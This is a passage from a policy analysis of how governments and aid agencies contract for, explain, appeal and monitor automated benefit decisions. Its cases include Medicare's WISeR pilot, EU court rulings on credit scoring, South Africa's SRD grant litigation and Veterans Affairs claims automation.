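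Standard terms are often weakest on **liability**, because suppliers commonly cap what they owe at about a year's fees. Suppose the agency pays $150,000 a year, and a fault forces it to reopen 20,000 files at $15 each. The work costs $300,000, twice the cap, before any compensation to families. The supplier may also argue that the agency caused the harm by choosing the threshold. A usable clause would therefore make the supplier liable for error rates worse than it promised and the agency liable for its own settings. Whatever the two agree, the agency should repair the harm to families before it pursues the supplier.

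**Exit and handover** terms make the other terms enforceable, since a supplier has little reason to honour them if the agency cannot leave. McElhinney and colleagues expect exits to be common in humanitarian work, where funding ends and suppliers abandon markets. They want the contract to cover data export, documentation, and a timetable for deleting or transferring data. The agency should test the export while relations are still good, by loading a copy of the register into another program and paying a few households from it.

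The opt-out term also depends on how the software works. If the software scores every record as soon as someone loads it, the agency cannot offer a family a review by a caseworker who has not seen the score.

If a supplier refuses these terms, McElhinney and colleagues advise against buying the system, calling the refusal a "procurement red line". They also warn that contract terms do not replace checking. After signing, someone at the organisation should monitor the supplier for changes in price, ownership, and links to state surveillance or defence.

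### What other frameworks give the buyer

The Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-22, a memorandum on buying AI, alongside M-25-21 in April 2025. It tells federal agencies to guard against dependence on one supplier through portable data and models, knowledge transfer, and clear pricing. Contracts must bar suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Contracts for high-impact AI must also enable the agency to follow M-25-21's minimum practices, including monitoring. The memorandum calls for notice before a supplier adds new AI features, which is weaker than SAFE AI's right to delay them.

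The EU AI Act imposes duties on the supplier, so a ministry does not have to negotiate for them. A high-risk system must come with instructions that cover its limits, its known risks, any changes planned in advance, how to interpret its output and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. The system must also log events automatically. Suppliers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

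The duties in the EU AI Act leave gaps that a ministry has to fill by contract. Suppliers prepare the detailed technical documentation for the authorities, and the Act gives deployers no general right to audit a supplier or postpone an update. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short if a claimant appeals late. Until the Act's high-risk duties begin to apply, a ministry may have only the contract to rely on.

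The UN Human Rights Council's 2025 report on AI procurement applies the UN Guiding Principles. Under these, a State that contracts out a service should make clear in the contract that it expects the company to respect human rights, and should be able to oversee the company's work. A ministry that accepts a contract with no right of inspection has given up oversight it was supposed to keep. This reasoning applies in countries with no AI law, but the ministry has to draft the clauses itself.

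### WISeR: paying suppliers for refusals

A contract can contain audit rights and penalties and still reward the wrong behaviour. A current example is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The pilot began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. Doctors who plan to provide certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, can ask for approval in advance. If they do not, a reviewer checks the claim before Medicare pays it. Six private companies carry out the reviews with the help of AI.

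The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, pays these companies a share of the money it does not spend. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation for a refused request. The agency takes the average Medicare payment for the treatment in that area and deducts a percentage for claims it would have refused anyway. The supplier receives 25% of the rest, adjusted for quality. With an invented average of $8,000 and a deduction of 3%, the result is:

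| | Best quality score | Worst quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment for the treatment | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| After the 3% deduction | $7,760 | $7,760 |
| 25% share | $1,940 | $1,940 |
| Quality adjustment | 100% | 90% |
| Supplier receives | $1,940 | $1,746 |

The supplier earns nothing for an approval. The worst possible quality score cuts its payment by 10%, but it could recover that loss by issuing about 11% more refusals of the same value, provided that nobody reverses them.

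The main safeguard is that the supplier gets no payment for a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, and must return the money if an appeal succeeds. But a doctor cannot appeal against the advance refusal. She has to provide the treatment with no guarantee of payment, submit the claim, have it denied and then appeal. If the doctor or patient gives up, the supplier earns as much from a wrongful refusal as from a correct one.

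The agency has reasons for trying this. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary surgery can injure people as well as waste money, and doctors paid per service have their own incentive to provide too many. An earlier scheme requiring advance approval for routine ambulance journeys cut spending without measurable harm to patients. That result supports advance approval, but it is much weaker evidence for paying reviewers per refusal, which CMS itself describes as novel.

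Software may approve a request on its own, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. This division is sensible because it reserves clinicians' time for the decisions that can hurt patients. But according to CMS, the clinicians work for the suppliers, whose income depends on refusals.

### What the WISeR records show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records in March 2026. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, the lawsuit cited a press report that the Texas supplier initially approved 62% of requests, rising to 84% after a person reviewed them. If the first figure is the software's own output, people reversed more than half of its refusals, which would be good evidence that the software refuses too many requests and that human review is needed.

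In September, EFF released about 1,000 pages showing that two suppliers refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. High refusal rates do not prove that the refusals were wrong, because the agency chose treatments it considered prone to waste. To find out whether they were wrong, clinicians with no stake in the result would have to review a sample of cases.

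The records are stronger evidence about the launch. About a month before it, the Ohio supplier, Innovaccer, warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. The agency kept to its date, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This was the safer way to fail for patients, but it meant that the programme would start in Ohio without screening requests. Suppliers were supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days.

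*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages in October, including the agency's letters to four of the six suppliers. Hanson describes the letters in a Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. The New Jersey supplier had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter and took responsibility for the backlog. The Arizona supplier had sent no decision letters, but said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The agency also questioned Virtix's pattern of refusals and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments.

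Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. In a separate survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

The agency has said publicly that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, using "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures", and that coverage rules have not changed. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) points out that this statement predates the records released in October, so it does not address them. The statement also does not address EFF's concern about whether the clinicians have enough time and authority to overrule the software. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded in May that the programme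 effectively transfers decision-making authority over some claims to the companies.

The letters show why the agency's contractual powers are worth having, but the agency used them only after patients were already waiting. A clause making launch depend on a passed test would have applied earlier, and a fixed fee per review would have removed the financial incentive to refuse.

### When the buyer is small

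Aid agencies rarely have Medicare's power over suppliers. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), written for Access Now, another digital-rights group, draws on 70 interviews and two workshops. It found that AI mostly enters aid organisations through updates and add-ons to products they already use, without a formal decision to adopt it. Purchasing rules that compare prices for a fixed product miss these additions. A charity may have signed the contract years ago, for a database that had no AI at the time.

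Interviews cannot show how common this is, but the clause on notice of changes still belongs in every software contract, including those that never mention AI. Coppi advises aid organisations to assume that any external digital system may contain algorithmic tools, especially if they cannot audit it.

Coppi also describes a growing imbalance of power between technology companies and non-profits, and between the few aid organisations with digital expertise and the many without it. Many small organisations depend on free licences from cloud companies, so they have no fees to withhold and little prospect of changing the terms. He reports that technology companies are shrinking their human rights teams and turning towards defence work.

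This is a serious objection to SAFE AI's red line. A charity with a $20,000 budget that insists on all eight terms may find that no large supplier will sell to it. It could end up with no system, or with staff using consumer chatbots privately, which is worse because nobody checks them.

Joint purchasing would help with part of this. Twenty charities that each spend $20,000 could offer a supplier a $400,000 contract and split a $40,000 audit for $2,000 each. They would first need to agree on their requirements, which takes time, and one faulty update could then harm families in all twenty programmes at once. Each charity would still have to test the system on its own population. The UN International Computing Centre already provides a related shared service, offering UN agencies hosting and a place to test AI safely.

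Donors could achieve a similar result without a joint contract by requiring the same supplier terms in every grant. A supplier that refused those terms would lose the business of all the donor's grantees, not just one charity. McElhinney and colleagues want donors to adopt SAFE AI as an expected standard, but a donor that demands audits should also pay for them.

An organisation that runs an openly available model on its own machines decides when to update it, keeps the logs, and can continue if the developer goes out of business. Coppi considers development led by aid organisations, using open-source systems and trusted outside providers, the best way to reduce risk, but accepts that most aid organisations cannot afford it or lack the skills in the short to medium term. McElhinney and colleagues note that an open model comes with no supplier on whom to impose duties, so the organisation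 takes on the testing, security and liability itself. Open models are not always inspectable either, because some developers release them without their training data.

For most small agencies, joint terms backed by donors look more realistic than running their own models. Until those exist, an agency can take three precautions without the supplier's consent. It can keep its own copy of the register and of every output, rerun the same test cases each month to detect unannounced changes, and restrict a product it cannot inspect to tasks where a mistake would do little harm. The cash-aid agency might let such a product draft messages to households, while its own staff decide whose payments to stop.

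## Notice, explanation and appeal

Some mistakes are obvious only to the family they affect. A caseworker can see that a household has not collected its cash for two months, and the supplier's logs may show which version of the software flagged it, but the mother knows that they could not collect it because a bridge was down. She has a right to tell the agency this through an appeal, because nobody should lose an income without a chance to answer. Appeals are also one of the few ways an agency can learn about errors that its records do not show. A staff review of the flag before the decision cannot fully replace an appeal unless staff speak to the family.

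### What an appeal needs

The family first has to know that someone has made a decision and that software had a part in it. A text message reading "payment stopped" gives the mother nothing to dispute, and adding a score of 0.83 would not help her much. A useful notice would state that the register shows no collection in March or April, that a program flagged the household for this reason, and that a caseworker agreed. She could then reply that the road was closed.

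She also needs to see the data, because the mistake may be in the record, such as a phone number that belongs to another family. And she needs enough time, because a seven-day limit is too short for someone who has to find a translator and walk to the nearest office.

The reviewer should not be the person who made the decision, and must be able to restore the payment. The reviewer must also be able to consider new evidence, because someone who sees only the original file will usually repeat the original mistake.

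Payments should also continue until the appeal is over. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they end someone's welfare payments, because an eligible person may otherwise have nothing to live on while waiting. Continuing payments could give every suspended household a reason to appeal. In the cash-aid example, caseworkers suspend 1,960 eligible and 1,440 ineligible households. Suppose they all appeal, aid is $100 a month, and each appeal takes a month. Continuing the payments would cost $144,000 in aid to ineligible households, while stopping them would take $196,000 from eligible ones. An agency that considers a wrongful suspension worse than a wrongful payment should therefore continue paying.

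### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid this restriction by adding a token human reviewer.

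The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) describes how a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and the general method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and added that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law's protection, because the lender that had refused the loan did not have the information SCHUFA was withholding, and SCHUFA said it had not made the decision.

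*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, from the law firm Bristows, reports that the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court observed that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, according to *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the barristers' chambers Cloisters. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports the Court's reasoning that companies could get around Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation. Bristows adds that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

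The ruling makes the reviewers' behaviour legally important for a benefits ministry. In the cash-aid example, caseworkers clear 3,100 of 6,500 flags, so a ministry could argue fairly convincingly that people make the decisions. If they cleared only 100, the flag would largely determine the outcome, as SCHUFA's score did. A court might still distinguish this case from SCHUFA's if the same ministry produces the score and makes the decision. The ministry would then have all the information, so the gap that worried the German court would not arise.

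A ministry can also rely on an exception for automated decisions that a law authorises, if that law includes suitable safeguards. Article 22 of the GDPR expressly guarantees human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a way to contest the decision only when the decision is based on a contract or on consent. For decisions authorised by law, the legislature has to write the safeguards. The preamble says these should include all three, as well as an explanation, but it is not binding in the way an article is. Claimants should therefore check the national statute to see whether they have these rights.

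### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025, the Court of Justice considered what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her showed very good credit standing, according to the judgment on BAILII, a free legal database. She could not have learned from that information why she was refused.

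The Austrian court appointed an expert to determine what CK would need. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that all this was true.

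The Court of Justice of the European Union required something simpler. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, entitles the person to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A formula alone is not enough. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the cash-aid example, that could be one sentence: "If you had collected your money in April, the program would not have flagged you."

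If a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must disclose that part to a court or supervisory authority for assessment, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025). A supplier can therefore no longer settle the matter just by claiming secrecy. But the process can be too slow for a family without money for food. An Austrian court first ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the Court of Justice gave its answer more than five years later.

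The GDPR right to an explanation applies only if the decision counts as automated. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader in this respect because it covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems, even if an official makes the final decision. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 26 separately requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.

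The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Article 86 does not create a right of appeal, so a claimant who receives a clear explanation of a wrong decision still has to challenge it under national law. The right depends on the high-risk classification, so benefits claimants may well have to wait until December 2027 to use it.

### Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom

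Canada's directive sets stricter duties for systems with higher impact levels. Under its 2023 text, a department using a system at Level I, the lowest level, does not have to give notice and only has to publish a general explanation of common results. For higher levels, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires a plain-language notice before the decision in every channel the service uses, including by post and in person. The department must also give clients a meaningful explanation with any decision that denies them a benefit or service.

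The directive is weaker on appeals. Departments must tell clients about any recourse available to them, but this duty does not create recourse where the programme's own law offers none. However, a department that uses proprietary software must keep every released version and retain the right to test it for an investigation or court case. A reviewer could then run the claimant's file through the version that produced the original result.

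The American memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to give people affected by high-impact AI timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The previous memorandum, from 2024, included a separate duty to notify people who receive an adverse decision, but M-25-21's minimum practices do not. A claimant may therefore have a right to human review of an AI system's decision without knowing that AI was involved.

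The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The law now generally permits significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which are important in disability benefit decisions. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful" human involvement, so the safeguards should still apply when an official merely signs the output. Agencies can now automate more freely, and people depend more on appeals to protect them.

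### South Africa: an appeal that allowed no new evidence

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults of working age with little or no income. People apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency checks each month whether they still qualify. The High Court of South Africa's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) describes two automated checks.

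The first check searches government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. A person who appears in one may have another source of money. But the records can be out of date, so a former student may still be listed as receiving a grant. For the second check, the system gets the total deposited that month from the applicant's bank. If the deposits exceed R624, the system refuses the grant, regardless of where the money came from. If the two checks conflict, the system follows the bank check. Because these rules are fixed, they might not count as AI, but they decide millions of cases.

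Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from a neighbour who has no bank account and wants her to pay his rent. The bank check counts the R700 as her income, and the agency refuses her grant for that month. She has 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal. Her best evidence would be a letter from the neighbour, but the rules barred appellants from submitting anything they had not provided with the application, and the application form had no place to upload such a letter. The tribunal would see the same deposit and could easily reach the same wrong answer.

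Social grant applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million between March and April 2022, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, after the government introduced stricter rules. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, links the fall to the updated digital process. But the rules also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so the fall does not measure the effect of automation alone.

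Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules. They cited a 2021 research estimate that the system falsely rejected 35% of eligible claimants, or about 4.5 million people. The researchers inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs. The estimate is plausible, but investigating a random sample of refused applicants would have given much stronger evidence.

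### What the High Court decided

In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala ruled for the campaigners on most points. He accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, but found that these safeguards excluded people who qualified. Both sides had accepted that the government's databases were unreliable, and the judge called it "absurd" to expect applicants to keep them up to date. He also found that the bank check made no allowance for the purpose of a deposit or for shared accounts.

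The judge declared both checks invalid, along with the online-only application rule. He held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, which would exclude the neighbour's R700. The government had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow. The judge corrected this by deleting "not" from the rule that appellants "may not" submit new evidence.

A wider appeal did not save the rest of the system, because the judge reasoned that people would still have to wait too long between applying and appealing. Someone who wins after three months has still gone three months without money for food, so an agency cannot use its appeal process to excuse checks that it knows are inaccurate.

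The judge also found that the government had intended the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. He noted that it had budgeted for only 10.5 million recipients, although it estimated that more than 18.3 million people qualified. The gap suggests such an intention, but the finding that the checks were inaccurate is more secure because it does not depend on anyone's motives.

### The government's appeal

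The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard it on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government's lawyers argued that about 15 million people are on the system and that replacing automated checks with human ones would cause "administrative paralysis". They admitted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have the information corrected. The Department of Social Development has called the bank check one of the "most effective and accurate" ways to find out an applicant's means, according to Daily Maverick (2026). The Treasury argued in the High Court that without the bank check, the grant would in effect become universal.

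Scale is a serious concern, since officials could not interview 15 million people every month. But the software could approve the clear cases, so that staff could concentrate on refusals that applicants dispute. The Treasury estimates that wider relief would cost at least R93 billion a year, but most of that would come from raising the grant and the income limit, so the estimate is a poor argument against better appeals.

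Many refusals may still be disputed. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Jason Brickhill, the campaigners' lawyer, told the court that there are a million appeals a month and that 99% fail. These are his figures, not findings by the court. He called the failure rate a "massive red flag". The rate could also mean that nearly all the refusals were correct, but an appeal that relies on the same records as the first decision cannot establish that.

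The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case to advise the court, argued that an automated decision about survival support requires individual, intelligible reasons. According to Roberts, the government's lawyer replied to criticism of the appeals by saying that applicants do receive reasons and can correct the relevant database. Correcting the database helps the former student if its owner acts quickly, but it does not help the woman with the neighbour's R700, because her bank record is accurate and the agency misinterpreted it.

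The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About eight million people receive the SRD grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. The policy meant to replace it cannot proceed until the court rules. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so applicants have had little benefit so far from a ruling they won almost two years ago.

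### Appeals against aid agencies

People who receive humanitarian aid rarely have a court that could make such a ruling. The 1946 treaty that gives the UN its immunity also requires it to provide ways of settling private-law disputes, but this requirement has not guaranteed claimants a hearing. When Haitians sought compensation for a cholera epidemic linked to UN peacekeepers, the UN refused to consider their claims, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. Charities generally lack this immunity, but a family may have no legal right to a charity's aid.

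Most aid agencies have complaint channels, such as telephone lines and help desks, which are useful for reporting a lost card or an abusive guard. But the person who answers may work for a partner organisation and have no access to the flag, the data or the payment system, so she can only record the complaint and forward it. If nobody who receives it can restore the payment, the complaint channel does not give the family an appeal.

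In 2025, the World Food Programme and UNHCR sorted refugee households in Kenya's Kakuma and Dadaab camps into categories of estimated need, and reduced or ended food aid for those in the less needy categories. Refugees protested, and some contested their category. The ranking used household data, but it is unclear how far an algorithm assigned the categories, so the dispute is better evidence about challenging a ranking than about AI. Whether a person or an algorithm puts a family in the wrong category, the family needs much the same things, including access to the facts recorded about it and to someone who can change the result.

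In *SAFE AI Framework*, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues propose a "right to know", partly informed by fieldwork in Kakuma. Under this right, communities should know when an organisation uses automation, how it makes its decisions and how to contest them. The right extends to people who never use the system. A refugee's data may pass through several agencies, and every system that processes it can affect her even if she never sees it. To appeal, she would need to know which agency's system had flagged her.

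The right to know also covers donors and partner organisations, who should be able to inspect and compare systems. This could help families indirectly, since donors, unlike refugees, can threaten to withdraw money. But knowing how a decision was made does not give anyone the power to reverse it. An agency could provide that power without giving up its legal immunity by appointing a reviewer from outside the programme and agreeing in advance to restore payments whenever the reviewer orders it.

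### How many families an appeal would help

In the cash-aid example, suppose 25% of the 1,960 wrongly suspended households appeal and 80% of those win. Suppose also that 10% of the 1,440 rightly suspended households appeal and all of them lose.

| | Wrongly suspended | Rightly suspended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not appeal | 1,470 | 1,296 | 2,766 |
| Appeal and lose | 98 | 144 | 242 |
| Appeal and win | 392 | 0 | 392 |
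| Total | 1,960 | 1,440 | 3,400 |

The appeals restore payments to 392 eligible households, but another 1,568 remain without them. If the agency counted only successful appeals as mistakes, it would conclude that 12% of its suspensions were wrong, when in fact 58% were.

A low appeal rate therefore does not show a low error rate. If the notice were so confusing that only 5% of the wrongly suspended households appealed, about 78 would win. The agency could report far fewer successful appeals than before, even though 1,882 eligible households would be without aid.

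Making it easier to appeal would help more households than improving the reviewers' judgement. If the reviewers never made a mistake but the appeal rate stayed at 25%, 490 households would get their payments back. If the reviewers were no more accurate than now but clearer notices and help with the forms raised the appeal rate to 50%, 784 would.

The agency can also use one family's appeal to help others. Suppose the collapsed bridge caused 600 of the wrongful suspensions. At the original rates, appeals would reinstate 120 of those households. Once the first few families explain about the bridge, the agency could reopen every suspension in the area and reinstate the other 480 without waiting for them to appeal.

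## Monitoring, independent review and the power to stop a system

Reopening every suspension near a collapsed bridge fixes a fault that families have already reported. An agency also has to find faults that nobody reports, including some that arose after it tested the system. It needs a rule for when to stop the system and someone with the authority to apply that rule.

### What changes after launch

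A system can get worse even if nobody touches the software, because the people, the policy or the data change. This is one form of drift. In the cash-aid example, 8,000 households who speak a language the agency never tested might arrive. Or the agency might decide that families with part-time work still qualify, while a score trained on older cases keeps flagging them. A new version from the supplier can also cause drift, so the contract should require notice of changes.

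Faults in the data can do the most sudden damage. If the company that hands out the cash stopped sending records from one district, after two months the fixed rule would flag every household there for not collecting its money.

The agency can detect that kind of fault without visiting anyone, by counting what goes into the system and what comes out. If the share of households with no collection record jumps from 3% to 15% in a month, a broken data feed is much more likely than 12,000 families having stopped collecting. Counts of flags by district and language can reveal faults in a similar way, but they don't show whether the new flags are right, because a real rise in ineligibility would look the same.

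The agency has to recheck a random sample of decided cases every month to measure errors. The reviewer should contact the household and decide the case afresh, without seeing the first decision. Complaints and staff reports can catch faults that the sample misses. A random sample of 200 files may well miss a fault that affects 40 families in one village, but aid workers there could hear of it within days. Their incident report should record when the fault began and which data and software version were involved, so that someone can trace other families with the same problem.

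### Deciding in advance when to pause

Suppose the cash-aid agency has raised its threshold and now telephones every household before suspending it. Only 5% of its suspensions are now wrong. It set a limit of 9% before launch, because it considers a wrongful suspension ten times as bad as a wrongful payment. Each month it rechecks 200 suspended households. It should find about ten wrongful suspensions, but by chance it may find seven in one month and fourteen in another.

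The next table shows how likely each possible trigger is to stop a system still performing at 5%, and how likely it is to catch one that has worsened to 12%.

| Pause if at least this many of 200 are wrong | Chance of a needless pause in a month | Chance of catching the worse system in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13% | 99% |
| 16 | 4% | 97% |
| 18 | 1% | 93% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 84% |
| 24 | Almost none | 53% |

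With a trigger of 16, the agency would have about a 42% chance of at least one needless pause over twelve months. A trigger of 18 reduces this to about 14% and still catches most serious failures in the first month. The agency could look for a cause at 14 and pause the system at 18. Small breaches would take longer to find. If the true rate rose to 9%, a trigger of 18 would go off in only about half of all months.

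Small groups, such as the displaced households, need a separate sample. Without a separate sample, the agency can combine six months of their results, but it will find problems later. The agency should also list events that justify a pause without statistical evidence, such as the suspension of a whole camp overnight.

Without a written trigger for stopping a system, the people who run it can always delay the decision by asking for another month of figures. Robodebt continued for almost three years after it was apparent that the scheme was probably illegal.

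### What continues during a pause

For the cash-aid system, the safe default is to continue payments and begin no new suspensions. Paying all 2,000 ineligible households $100 a month would cost $200,000 a month, or 2% of the programme's payments. Meanwhile, staff could search for repeated identity numbers and telephone people, as they might have done before the software. The agency should also reopen all suspensions made since the last satisfactory recheck, because the fault probably began before anyone noticed it.

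A system that approves applications is harder to pause, because new applicants may get nothing while it is off. The agency needs trained staff to take over urgent cases, or a rule that lets it pay people provisionally. The Government of Canada's guide to peer review lists contingency plans among the documents reviewers should see for systems at Levels III and IV. An agency should also rehearse its plan with caseworkers who joined after the launch.

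Someone must have the power to pause the system, preferably a named official outside the project team who does not need the supplier's consent. Restarting it should require new test results on the repaired version. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. The article sets no threshold for how many wrongful refusals amount to such a danger, so a ministry still needs to set its own.

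### Claims automation at Veterans Affairs

It is hard to tell whether software is causing errors when staffing and workloads change at the same time. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has this problem with the tool it uses for veterans' disability claims.

The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, describes Automated Decision Support, a tool that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses for more than 170 diagnostic codes. The tool, part of a $485 million contract with IBM, searches a veteran's file and federal records for key evidence and summarizes it for the employee who decides the claim. Files can run to thousands of pages, so a good summary saves a lot of time, but one that omits evidence may determine the outcome of the claim.

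Kime reports in *VA’s Automated Benefits System Made Errors* that in 2023 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), an internal watchdog, found that automation had contributed to inaccurate ratings in 27% of claims for high blood pressure. The tool had missed relevant evidence and listed false evidence. VA improved the tool, and the inspector general accepted VA's progress in December 2025.

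Staff still report that an automated tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits (Hogan, 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*). A member of Congress had passed on similar reports from staff in July (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Jason Anderson, who decided claims until May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss". It helped him process more claims, but he often had to correct an error or find something it had missed.

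VA's published accuracy figures suggest the opposite, at least up to August 2026. In the spring, staff decided about 94% of individual medical issues correctly, but only 84% of whole claims. The rate for whole claims is lower because a claim can contain several issues. If each of three issues has a 94% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.94³, or 83%. The rate for individual issues was close to 97% in early 2022 and fell to 90% before rising again. VA's target is 98%.

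Most of the evidence for a decline comes from NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026). It is weaker than it first looks, but so is the evidence for an improvement:

| Figure | What it establishes | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free claims rose from about 79% in 2024 to 83% in August 2026 | VA's reviewers found fewer errors | Staff hired for a surge in claims gained experience |
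| Denials rose from 35% of claims in fiscal 2024 to 39% in late 2025 | VA refused a larger share of claims | More of the claims may have been weak |
| Pending requests for a second review doubled | More veterans were waiting | VA made more decisions, or reviewed them more slowly |
| About 9,600 of more than 10,000 court appeals in fiscal 2025 involved errors | Many cases that reached the court had been handled badly | Veterans with strong cases are likelier to go to court |

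None of these figures separates the tool's effect from other causes. VA has lost 2,400 claims processors since early 2025, made overtime compulsory at times, and held staff to production targets. Employees told NOTUS that this pressure causes mistakes. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, suggested that the software could make the problem worse because some staff have an incentive to think, "AI said it’s good, I’ll just click approve." His account of automation bias under a quota is plausible, but his clients are mostly people whose claims went wrong.

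The department replies that its accuracy has risen and that people make the decisions. Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, told Congress that the number of appeals had grown but that veterans still appealed about 11% of decisions. A steady rate is some evidence against a collapse in quality, but it is weaker evidence because veterans cannot easily tell when a summary has omitted something they submitted.

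VA could settle much of this at modest cost. Its specialists already recheck three to five random claims from each employee every month. For each error, they could record whether the summary omitted or misstated the evidence. VA could also withhold the summary from a small random share of claims to see whether employees do better with or without it.

The rechecks would also need a stricter standard. Lisa Van Haeren, an audit director in the inspector general's office, told NOTUS that VA's reviewers use a limited checklist, while her auditors look for any departure from law or policy and find more errors. So the true share of error-free claims is probably below 83%. The improvement since 2024 could still be real if the checklist has stayed the same.

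### What an outside recheck found

VA officials have assured Congress that humans remain in control. One said that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs*. Devlin said the automation "will not deny a claim", according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. Some other VA benefits can be granted without human involvement. When a veteran dies of a condition linked to military service, an automated system can apply fixed rules to grant the family's claim, set the payment and send the letter. Staff handle only the claims that the system cannot grant.

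The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) rechecked a random sample of 160 of about 8,100 automated grants. The evidence supported most of them. But none of the 160 decisions listed the evidence properly, and 145 letters left out findings in the family's favour that would have been binding in later decisions. Nine grants led to wrong payments. The best estimate for all the grants is therefore 418 wrong payments, or 5%, although the true number could easily be anywhere from 124 to 713. The review's summary gives the figure as "at least 2 percent", a cautious lower limit that a hurried reader could mistake for the best estimate.

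VA's own quality checks did not always catch these defects. Its checklist for automated decisions covered whether the software had followed its rules and granted the right claims, but left out much of what the law requires in a decision letter. VA responded that staff checklists are meant to catch human inconsistency, which software does not have. This is a fair reason not to check the same rule repeatedly, but someone still has to check each rule against the law once. An analyst had reported the incomplete lists of evidence in April 2020, but VA closed the report that month without making any changes.

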